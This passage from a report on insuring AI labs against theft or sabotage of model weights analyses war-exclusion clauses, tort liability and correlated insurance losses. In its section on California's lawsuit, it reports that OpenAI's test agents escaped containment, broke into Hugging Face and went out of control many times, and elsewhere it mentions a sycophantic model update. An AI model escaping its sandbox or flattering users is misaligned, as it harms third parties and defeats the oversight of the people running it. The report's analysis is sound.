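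The 2021 clauses define a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information" in another state. This definition does not include copying, so even the strictest clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, seems not to exclude a theft in which spies copy the weights without altering or disrupting anything.

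The insurer could reply that the spies destroyed information when they deleted the logs of their intrusion. This argument has some basis, because the 2021 clause excludes losses that result even indirectly from a cyber operation. But the lab's losses come from the copying and would be the same if the logs had survived.

The Lloyd's Market Association's revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) closed this gap. Its definition includes operations to "copy, remove, manipulate" or destroy information, and the other revised clauses use the same definition. The revised No. 1 therefore excludes a state's theft of the weights even if nobody outside the lab ever notices. The common view that quiet espionage falls outside the cyber-war exclusions is correct only for the clauses that require major harm.

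The reinsurer Munich Re kept the old list of verbs in its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), so a lab whose policy uses that wording could still argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to copying.

### Does a stolen model impair a state's security?

Under the revised Nos. 2, 3 and 4, a theft outside wartime falls under the full exclusion only if it makes some country an "impacted state". This can happen in two ways. The first is serious disruption of an essential service, such as banking, health care or utilities, which copying a file does not cause. The second is "a major detrimental impact" on a state's "security or defence". This is harder to rule out, because a hostile state that stole a frontier model might be able to use it to find flaws in military networks or help plan operations.

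The lab could answer that its country has lost no capability, because the armed forces can do everything they could do before the theft and the lab still has the model. This argument is strong under the Lloyd's bulletin, which refers to impaired "security capabilities", but weaker under the model clauses, because "security or defence" is a broader phrase. If spies stole the plans for a new fighter jet, most people would say they had harmed the country's defence, even though the theft did not affect the jets themselves.

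However, the insurer must also show that the harm is major and has already happened. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* applies where an operation "has had" such an impact, but a thief might not use the model against anyone for a year. By then the insurer may have paid the claim, or the model may be out of date.

No court has decided how serious the harm must be for the exclusion to apply. Simmons & Simmons call the test for harm to a state's functioning a high threshold, and ask whether the exclusion would still apply if a state restored its security quickly. If the speed of recovery matters, the policyholder has the better argument after an ordinary attack, because engineers can repair a network, but the insurer might have it after a model theft, because nobody can retrieve the copy.

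The lab's own statements could also count against it. A company that has told lawmakers its weights are vital to national security would find it harder to argue in court that losing them did the country no great harm. The lab should still win if the model is an ordinary commercial one, because courts read exclusions narrowly. The outcome is much less certain for a model that the armed forces use or that a government has treated as a military asset.

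Even then, two variations in the wording could preserve the lab's cover. No. 4 does not apply the impacted-state test to a computer outside the impacted state. If spies copied an American lab's weights from a data centre in Ireland and harmed American security, the lab would seem to keep its cover. Some insurers' own clauses do not apply where the operation affects only the insured company. The LMA's list includes several of these, including clauses from AIG and Zurich. A theft from a single lab seems to meet that condition, although an insurer could argue that the theft also affected the country if it harmed national security.

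The revised Nos. 2, 3 and 4 also exclude any cyber operation that is part of a war or of the "immediate preparation" for one, whether or not it does major harm. If a state stole the weights a few weeks before it invaded a neighbour, the insurer could refuse the claim without showing any effect on national security.

### Who must prove that a state did it?

The insurer bears the burden of proof under all the LMA's model clauses, as it usually does with exclusions. The clauses differ in what counts as proof and in what happens while proof is pending.

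Under the 2021 clauses, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the hacked computer is located blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference, and it pays nothing in the meantime. If the government takes unreasonably long, stays silent or says it can't tell, the insurer has to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible. A lab could therefore go months without insurance money for investigators when it most needs them.

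The revised A clauses drop the payment freeze. Both sides must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's formal statement but doesn't have to. The B versions, such as the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), leave out attribution, and a syndicate that uses one must explain to Lloyd's how it will handle it. According to Ryan Specialty, some other insurers require a formal finding by a recognised authority, such as the FBI or the intelligence agency of a G7 country, while others reserve the right to decide for themselves.

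The type of evidence would probably be similar in every case. Merck's insurers hired a security firm, Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. An insurer could also cite criminal charges, intelligence reports and the thieves' own boasts. In *State attribution won't settle whether a war exclusion applies*, Alexandra Lyons, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Garlick that a government's accusation is likely to be important evidence but not necessarily conclusive. Even if the government names the right culprit, the insurer still has to show that the attack meets the rest of the exclusion's terms.

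When a government has only partly attributed an attack to a state, coverage can depend on the policy's wording. In March 2026, an American medical device manufacturer was attacked. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department stated in court filings that Iran's intelligence ministry had carried out the attack. But when Ryan Specialty reviewed the case in July, neither the US cybersecurity agency CISA nor the G7 countries jointly had made a formal attribution. Ryan Specialty concluded that, for the same attack and damage, an insurer might pay if the policy required a formal finding but might refuse if the policy let it judge for itself.

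Governments can also disagree about who was responsible. For example, the United States might blame China for copying an American lab's weights from a data centre in a third country, while that country's government says it cannot tell who did it. The 2021 clauses make the host country's view the main factor, even if the United States has better intelligence. The revised A clauses would let a court weigh both statements. A denial by the accused state would carry little weight, since Russia also denied responsibility for NotPetya.

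A well-executed model theft will most likely not become public, judging by how few top-level state attacks RAND's experts had seen disclosed. Intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they identified the thief, and an insurer can't cite evidence that it isn't allowed to see. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, so this secrecy usually helps the lab. But it also gives a lab with a strict exclusion a financial reason not to name a state publicly, even when its own investigators are confident and other labs would benefit from the warning.

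The closest public comparison to espionage against a lab is a US indictment charging 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard over intrusions into companies. Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, judged that cyber policies should probably cover such attacks, but that delays in identifying the attackers could hold up claims.

### Three attacks on a lab

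The table applies the clauses to three cases. In the first, a foreign intelligence service quietly copies the weights. In the second, a criminal gang copies them while its home state knowingly tolerates the theft. In the third, a state destroys or corrupts the lab's model and its backups. "Covered" means only that the war exclusion does not apply, so the trade-secret exclusion and the policy's other terms could still reduce the payment. The table assumes the insurer can prove who was responsible and that there is no war.

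| Clause | Spies copy the weights | Tolerated criminals copy the weights | A state destroys the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old "hostile or warlike" clause, as read in Merck's case | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| 2021 No. 1 (LMA 5564) | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded |
| 2023 No. 1 (LMA 5564A) | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| 2023 No. 2 (LMA 5565A) | Lower limit, or excluded if the harm to security is major | Covered | Lower limit, or excluded if the harm to the state is major |
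| 2023 No. 3 (LMA 5566A) | Covered unless the harm to security is major | Covered | Covered unless the harm to the state is major |
| 2023 No. 4 (LMA 5567A) | As No. 3, but always covered for computers outside the affected state | Covered | As No. 3, but always covered for computers outside the affected state |
| Type 5 | Probably covered | Covered | Depends on a forceful response and on wide damage to infrastructure |

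The revised clauses don't exclude thefts in the middle column, where a state tolerates the gang responsible. They apply to operations "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state", and a police force that ignores a gang is not directing or controlling it. The exclusion still wouldn't apply if an intelligence agency bought the weights from the gang a month later, because the theft was already complete. If the agency ordered the theft in advance, though, the case belongs in the first column. The 2021 phrase, "by or on behalf of a state", is vaguer, and an insurer might apply it to a gang that stole the weights hoping to sell them to its government.

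A single lab's loss could most plausibly harm a whole country if an attack destroyed its model. If hospitals and banks relied on the model and could not switch to another, an insurer could argue that the attack had disrupted essential services. If the armed forces relied on it, they would lose a capability that they would keep if someone only copied the weights.

After the criminal theft, the invented lab's insurers paid $130 million on the narrow reading of the trade-secret exclusion. If spies had done the same thing without demanding a ransom, the covered loss would be $120 million, and the insurers would owe $110 million after the retention. They would owe nothing under the revised No. 1, and $25 million under No. 2 with a hypothetical lower limit of that amount. The war exclusion matters less for theft than for sabotage, because the $400 million in sales lost to cheap copies in the earlier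 example was uninsured whoever the thief was. If a state had poisoned the model, the revised No. 1 would remove nearly all of the $297 million that the insurers might otherwise have owed.

The layers of a tower may also carry different exclusions, so the first insurer might accept that theft by spies is covered and pay its $50 million, while the next insurer up refuses to pay.

### Are the exclusions reasonable?

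Insurers defend the exclusions mainly by arguing that a state could cause more losses at once than they could bear. Turk argues in the bulletin that states may design attacks to disrupt other countries, so widespread failure may be the purpose. The law firm Allens, in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), also says that many policyholders would probably suffer losses together. Insurers also have little data on what states can do or intend to do, which was the original reason for excluding war.

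Policyholders' advocates reply that the new clauses go well beyond war. In *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022), the law firm Anderson Kill objected that Lloyd's was broadening the traditional exclusion when customers already struggled to find adequate cover. The broker Marsh argued in *Moving towards clarity* that insurers should not inadvertently exclude attacks unrelated to war, and it negotiated changes with Munich Re and the LMA. Ryan Specialty objects to the role of attribution, because a company's payout can depend on a diplomatic decision it cannot influence.

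For model theft, the objections to the exclusions are more convincing than the defence. Lloyd's accepts that not all state-backed attacks pose a systemic risk, and quietly copying one lab's weights doesn't pose one, at least until someone uses the copy. The revised No. 1 excludes it anyway. A clause that excludes state-backed attacks only when they cause major harm deals with the insurers' main worry and leaves the lab with more cover. But insurers have good reason to doubt that they can price an attack by a state with 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars, whether or not it affects anyone else. Excluding such attacks also means the premium mainly reflects the risk from weaker thieves.

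A lab that wants protection against state attacks could look for a policy that expressly covers them. *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) described one in July 2026. At the time, the US Treasury was also reconsidering whether the federal terrorism backstop could cope with catastrophic state attacks. But a frontier lab may not qualify as critical infrastructure, and a policy designed for disrupted services might not pay if spies only copy a model.

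## How much of the harm would a lab or its insurer have to pay?

War exclusions affect what a lab recovers after a theft. People whom the thief later harms with the model usually can't claim on the lab's policy. They have to sue the lab, and its insurers then pay only what the lab owes, up to the policy limit.

A catastrophe therefore produces four amounts, each normally smaller than the one before it: the social harm, the part for which the lab is legally liable, the part the lab can afford to pay, and the part its insurers cover. For the invented lab, the social harm is $50 billion and insurers cover at most $300 million, or 0.6% of it. Limits on the lab's liability and on what it can afford account for much of the difference.

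### Is a lab liable for a thief's crimes?

No known court ruling addresses harm done with stolen model weights, so lawyers must reason from cases about other dangerous things that someone failed to lock up. In the United States, most victims would sue for negligence. They would have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that its security fell short of reasonable care, that this caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

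Duty is probably the easiest part of a claim against a lab to establish. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for RAND, found that the ordinary duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property already applies to AI developers, including when they store their models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considered two hypothetical thefts. In one, an insider steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. In the other, a foreign adversary intercepts a copy on its way to a government laboratory for testing, and does the same. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law applies to both, but products liability, the law on defective goods, does not, because the lab never sold or distributed the copy.

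The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law, someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant, such as a lab, if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, leaving anthrax unlocked is careless because someone might steal it, so the theft wouldn't excuse whoever left it unlocked.

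Courts make some exceptions for policy reasons. For example, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly. According to Ramakrishnan, courts are less willing to make these exceptions when someone steals a dangerous thing from the defendant, at least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. The lab would argue that its model is more like a car than anthrax, since nearly everyone uses it for harmless work. The victims would respond by citing the lab's own tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

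Those tests would also help victims show that the harm was foreseeable. According to the RAND primer, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, though in practice some require it to have been especially foreseeable. Victims could cite the labs' precautions and the public debate about misuse, and the lab could respond that the risk is new. States might well disagree, as they already do about liability for the misuse of guns.

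Next, the victims must show that the lab's security was unreasonably weak. Courts give much weight to what other companies in the industry do, and the RAND primer lists strong security for model weights among the practices that developers should consider. If every other lab encrypted its weights and one didn't, that would be strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan describes unusually careful handling by OpenAI, whose staff delivered a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards.

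A lab can take reasonable care and still have its weights stolen. It would have trouble defending itself if the thief were one amateur with $1,000, but if the thieves were 1,000 state specialists with a billion dollars, it might persuade a jury that no company could have stopped them. If so, labs are least likely to be liable when the thieves are those most able to cause a catastrophe.

Many claims that get this far could still fail on causation. The victims have to link the attack to the stolen model, which is hard if the thieves leave no trace of the tools they used. Even then, the lab can argue that the thieves could have done the same with a model that anyone can download. This defence gets stronger the longer the thieves wait, as downloadable models catch up. Ramakrishnan cites a remark from April 2026 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open Chinese models would match the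 hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

The general duty of care also mainly concerns physical harm. The economic loss rule can bar negligence claims by people who have lost only money. If the gang from the earlier example shut down a city's water supply, someone who fell ill from dirty water would have a better claim than a restaurant owner who closed for a week, even though lost business could be most of the harm.

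Victims in other countries face further obstacles. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, writes that it can be unclear which court may hear a case and whose law applies, and that standards of compensation differ. Tran also argues that no single state would have the capacity to remedy the worst AI harms.

A lab could be liable for a larger share of the harm after a compromise than after a theft. If an intruder poisons a model and the lab goes on selling it, the victims may include customers who know which model they used and have a contract with the lab. Products liability might also apply, since a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot counts as a product. Contracts may limit what customers can claim, but those limits wouldn't apply to an injured bystander who hadn't signed one.

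Legal uncertainty can be expensive for a lab even if it has a good defence. The lab might face lawsuits in dozens of states, each with its own rules and juries. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect that the cost and risk of fighting a plausible case would often lead a lab or its insurer to accept a large settlement.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's current lawsuit against OpenAI will test how courts think about foreseeability. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general began investigating after the attack. The state sued on 16 November.

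The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment they could escape from. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

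That reply may not help it much. A danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable, and the state already relies on OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. People harmed by a stolen model could use the same kind of evidence, because labs have also warned publicly about the theft of their weights.

The case differs from a theft because OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no outsider's crime came between the alleged carelessness and the harm. If California cannot show that this attack was foreseeable, a claim over stolen weights will look weaker. Even if it can, the victims of a theft will still have to address the thief's role in causing the harm.

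The suit also won't determine what victims can recover, because the state is seeking civil penalties and court-ordered changes at OpenAI rather than compensation. Its claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence. The unfair-competition claim depends partly on the allegation that OpenAI's assurances about safety were misleading. A lab that exaggerated how well it guarded its weights might face a similar claim.

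OpenAI's insurers could not pay penalties in unfair-competition suits that California's attorney general brings, because section 533.5 of the state's Insurance Code bars insurance from covering them.

### How much cover can a lab buy?

The best-known figure for a frontier lab's insurance is OpenAI's. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing an October 2025 Financial Times report, put the company's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, arranged through Aon. Accounts of the amount conflicted, and OpenAI may have bought more since. The company expected about $13 billion in revenue that year, so $300 million was about eight days of revenue.

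Standalone AI liability policies are smaller, and a frontier lab would need to combine six of the largest to match OpenAI's reported cover. After the new AI exclusions began to take effect in January 2026, PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reported limits of $2 million to $50 million for these policies, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. They suit a company that fears its chatbot will give a customer bad advice.

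In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at the insurer AIUC, estimated the most coverage that private insurers would ever provide to one company. The largest liability and property policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, with combined limits in the low tens of billions. Trout concluded that the maximum was "certainly no greater than $20 billion".

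This is an informed guess based on existing policies, and it probably overstates the coverage a lab could get, since airlines and nuclear plants have decades of accident records and labs do not. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, according to the same article. They could pay $20 billion, but few would want to risk so much on one customer with so little history.

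Even the ceiling is not very large compared with a leading lab's current revenue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). At that rate, $20 billion is about three and a half months of revenue, $300 million is less than two days, and $50 million is under seven hours. These figures help explain the warning in Anthropic's prospectus about insurers' capacity.

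Even these limits overstate what insurers would pay after a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion would probably rule out claims over the water utilities. Policies may also cap each claim at a lower amount. In Trout's example, 50 groups of customers sue a company over a data breach, and the company's policy has a cap of $5 million per claim. Because all the lawsuits come from one breach, they count as one claim, and the insurer pays $5 million in total, not $250 million.

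Victims have their strongest negligence claims for injury and property damage, but those losses could be excluded from both a lab's cyber policy and a general liability policy with one of the new AI exclusions. A lab with $300 million of cyber cover could therefore be uninsured for the lawsuits it is most likely to lose. According to PYMNTS, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

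### What could the lab pay from its own money?

When insurance runs out, the lab has to pay. According to Semafor, OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by October 2025, and Anthropic $32 billion. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes this use of investors' money as self-insurance and reports that Anthropic was paying an unknown part of its copyright settlement from its own funds.

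A lab that plans to pay damages from investors' money is self-insured only in a loose sense. It hasn't transferred the risk to anyone, and money that investors provided for new data centres may be spent before a court awards damages. Victims have no special right to the money unless the lab sets it aside. The arrangement avoids the moral hazard of insurance, but only for losses the company can survive.

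Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay all the damages a court might order. Bankruptcy limits how much its owners can lose, so they have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that limit. The owners of a company worth $5 billion lose $5 billion whether it owes $10 billion or $200 billion.

Ramakrishnan gives an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. A developer has $5 billion of assets and, without precautions, faces a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety programme. The first three columns below come from the example, and the others follow from it if the developer must always pay for the damage, up to the value of its assets.

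| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage ($ million) | Developer's expected loss ($ million) | Cost plus developer's loss ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 |

The developer does best with the basic programme, at a total cost to itself of $60 million. Society would do far better with the comprehensive programme, which costs $190 million more and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected damage, nearly all of it to people other than the developer.

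The table assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it did nothing wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued for a rule of this kind, like the one for unusually dangerous activities. Victims would not have to prove that a lab's security was careless. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because of bankruptcy. A careful developer may owe nothing under a negligence rule, so extra precautions can keep it solvent even if the harm occurs, whereas under strict liability they only make bankruptcy less likely.

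The numbers partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer has an incentive to adopt it, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing, compared with $60 million for the basic programme. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, at $200 million, then on these figures the developer would choose the basic programme and risk liability. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence law gives it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme too. That seems right only if its managers fear bankruptcy more than a simple expected-value calculation would suggest, which they may well do.

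Strict liability has another drawback. In a paper that Robinette summarises, Mark Geistfeld argues that it would greatly increase the total cost of insurance, because a lab's liability insurer would often pay for injuries that the victims' own health insurance already covers. Under strict liability, a lab would owe compensation for more of the harm but would have no more money to pay it with.

Trout examined whether frontier labs are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by considering whether each could survive a $20 billion liability, the most that insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and would almost certainly have survived. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have failed. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little spare cash but might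 have raised more from investors.

Anthropic's financial position has since improved. Trout put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion, and it now takes in that much in less than two weeks. It could probably raise $20 billion if its investors still believed in the business. However, the same Fortune report said that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending. In a bankruptcy, suppliers and lenders would also have claims, and the victims might have to share what was left.

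Trout concluded that labs' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause isn't the main reason they take too little care. The argument rests partly on a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks the heads of the companies wouldn't behave differently, because the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence matter more. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but it deserves some weight because it contradicts Trout's earlier work. Trout still favours compulsory insurance, for other reasons.

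That conclusion does not hold for larger harms. Ramakrishnan notes that some kinds of misuse could bankrupt even the richest developers, and uses a hypothetical with $1 trillion of damage or more. Alphabet can ignore the risk of bankruptcy from a $20 billion judgment, but not from one 50 times as large. The two authors are mostly describing different amounts of harm. Together, their arguments imply that insurance has a small role in solving this problem. The richest companies can already pay for harms below $20 billion, and private insurers won't cover more than that. More cover would mainly help the victims of smaller labs, and only up to that limit.

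### The invented lab's catastrophe

Suppose the invented lab, one of the smaller ones, has $5 billion of assets to pay victims with. Thieves steal its model and cause $50 billion of harm. A court finds that the lab's security was negligent and holds it liable for half the harm. It isn't liable for the rest, which consists of purely economic losses and losses that nobody can trace to the model. The asset and liability figures are invented, like the others.

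The yearly chance of this catastrophe is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. The last column multiplies each amount by that chance.

| | Amount | Share of the harm | Expected amount per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social harm | $50 billion | 100% | $50 million |
| The lab's legal liability | $25 billion | 50% | $25 million |
| What the lab can pay from its own assets | $5 billion | 10% | $5 million |
| The most its insurers would pay | $300 million | 0.6% | $300,000 |

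The victims could collect at most $5.3 billion from the lab and its insurers combined, and less if other creditors took a share. The lab would go bankrupt owing them another $19.7 billion. Nobody would owe anything for the remaining $25 billion of harm.

Any of these amounts except the first could fall to zero without changing the victims' losses. If the jury decided that the lab had taken reasonable care, the lab would owe nothing, and its insurers would pay only for its defence. If the thieves had attacked water utilities, an infrastructure exclusion could leave the lab to pay the damages itself.

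The $300,000 a year that insurers would expect to pay for catastrophes also hardly depends on how much harm one causes. If the thieves caused $500 billion of harm instead, the expected social harm would rise from $50 million a year to $500 million, but the insurers would still expect to pay $300,000. Their expected payments depend much more on ordinary thefts. If every theft used up the whole limit, they would expect to pay $6 million a year, and only a twentieth of that would be for catastrophes.

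Suppose the lab could buy cover up to Trout's ceiling of $20 billion. The insurers' expected payment for the catastrophe would rise to $20 million a year, which would give them a much better reason to inspect the lab's security. But if they had to hold the full $20 billion in reserve, and investors still wanted an 8% return, the capital alone would cost $1.6 billion a year, more than the $1 billion the lab spent on training the model.

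## Could one theft cause losses across many insurers at once?

The invented lab's insurers would owe at most $300 million under its policies, whatever a thief does with the model. But they may also insure other labs, the lab's customers and the companies the thief attacks, and each of those policies has its own limit. This build-up of policies exposed to one event is called accumulation. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers might absorb a very large loss from one company but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many companies at once.

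### Why pooling needs independent losses

Pooling works because most members have a good year when one has a bad year. How well it works depends on the number of policies, n, and on the correlation between any two of them, r. The correlation is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always arrive together. For n equal policies with the same correlation between every pair:

**variance of the average loss = variance of one policy × (r + (1 − r)/n)**

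The formula follows from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the policies' total loss is the sum of n single-policy variances and n(n − 1) terms for the links between policies, each r times as large. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss, which is r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of one policy. Selling more policies shrinks the (1 − r)/n part towards zero but leaves r unchanged, so pooling cannot reduce the variance of the average below r times that of one policy.

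| Pool | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average loss, compared with one policy's |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 independent firms | 0 | 3% |
| Five independent labs | 0 | 45% |
| Five linked labs | 0.5 | 77% |
| 1,000 slightly linked firms | 0.05 | 23% |

Five labs are too few for pooling to work well even if their losses are independent, and a correlation of 0.5 removes more than half of the benefit pooling would otherwise provide. The last row may matter more to an ordinary cyber insurer, because with a correlation of only 0.05, a pool of 1,000 firms spreads risk about as well as a pool of 20 independent ones.

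Suppose one insurer covers five labs like the invented one, each with a 2% yearly chance of theft and $300 million of cover, and every theft leads to a claim for the full amount. The insurer's expected loss is $30 million a year whether or not the thefts are correlated. If they are independent, it would owe the full $1.5 billion about once in 300 million years. Now suppose that in any year there is a 50% chance that the labs share a decisive weakness, so thieves steal from all of them or none. The correlation is then 0.5, and the insurer has about a 1% chance each year of owing the full $1.5 billion, so it would need far more capital for the same expected loss.

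### Four ways for losses to arrive together

A flaw in a product or service that several labs use could let an intruder into all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Intruders who got in through a shared supplier could steal model weights or alter them. AI also makes such flaws easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders benefit too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

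Thefts could be correlated even if the labs had no supplier in common. An intelligence agency that wants frontier weights has reason to try every lab that has them. If RAND is right that the top countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, an agency from one of those countries could target all the labs in the same year.

A thief could also use one stolen model to attack many insured companies, and the victims' own insurers would pay for the losses. If 1,000 companies each claimed $2 million, their insurers would owe $2 billion, nearly seven times the invented lab's total cover.

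Criminals already use AI to attack more widely. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes a criminal who used AI tools in early 2026 to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries, mostly by finding weak passwords. It also describes a July 2026 ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out in full, from the break-in to the ransom demand. The paper doesn't link either attack to stolen weights. Stolen weights would give a thief a better model without the lab's supervision, but criminals can already do harm without them. The effect on claims was still small at the start of 2026. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reported on a review by the broker Willis of 5,500 cyber claims up to January 2026, in which AI did not yet appear as a separate cause of losses.

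If an attacker altered a lab's model, the change could harm thousands of the lab's customers in the same week. Theft alone would not do this, because it leaves the lab's own model unchanged. Each customer might claim on its own policy and also sue the lab. A change to a model can spread fast. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, many users found it sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update a week later.

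Finally, a fall in AI companies' shares could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrive. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. They argue that even insurers that had sold no AI policies would suffer if confidence collapsed. An insurer with $10 billion of capital and $4 billion in shares would lose $1.2 billion if those shares fell by 30%, before it paid any claims. Either theft or compromise could start such a fall, but this is the most speculative of the four possibilities. One theft would mainly hurt the shares of one lab, unless investors concluded that no lab could protect its models. A compromise that harmed thousands of businesses could more plausibly make companies stop buying AI.

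### How many companies depend on the same models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, according to the best-known estimate, which Trout and colleagues take from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. This is only a rough guide to insurers' exposure, because a company that uses a model to draft emails has less to lose than one that lets it make payments. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on these three providers.

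The danger is reduced because each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups should help much more after an outage than after a hidden alteration, because developers switch only once they notice something is wrong.

Leung and colleagues judged the failure of a major model against their six insurability criteria. They concluded that the losses would not be independent, the maximum loss would have no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. None of the products they catalogued covers the build-up of such losses across the market.

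The risk-modelling company CyberCube tried to organise the possibilities in 2026. In its framework, Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families of events:

- legal claims over how a model was made or what it produces, such as copyright lawsuits
- wrong output that a person then acts on
- wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself
- injury and physical damage
- attacks that use AI or exploit it, including poisoned training data
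- failures in the AI supply chain, including a compromised or unavailable model

They consider supply-chain failures among the most systemic because a single failure can affect every user of a model at once. In their example, which involved no intruder, the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release in June 2026. The model returned on 1 July.

None of CyberCube's six families explicitly includes the theft of weights. A poisoned model fits the framework directly, but a theft would fit mainly through what the thief did next. The framework has a grid for marking which of 11 types of policy cover each family, but CyberCube left every square blank. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, treats the blanks as the main point because the answers depend on each insurer's policy wording and appetite for risk. The framework can help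 an insurer list its exposures, but the insurer still has to estimate how much it would pay.

### What have past events cost insurers?

Three incidents show how differently a widespread computer failure can affect insurers. All the amounts are estimates.

| Event | What happened | Loss to victims | Insured loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread from Ukraine | $10 billion | About $3 billion |
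| SolarWinds, 2020 | Spies entered many organisations through one company's software | No comparable figure | $90 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty security update crashed computers | $5.4 billion, for large US companies only | $0.4–1.5 billion |

Artemis, a reinsurance news site, put NotPetya's insured losses at about $3.3 billion, with Merck's claim a large share of the total. Most of the losses were for business interruption under property policies. Reinsurance News noted that insurers had not designed many of the affected policies to cover cyberattacks. An insurer that counted only its cyber policies would have missed most of its exposure, and one that counts only its AI policies today could miss exposure to a model theft in the same way.

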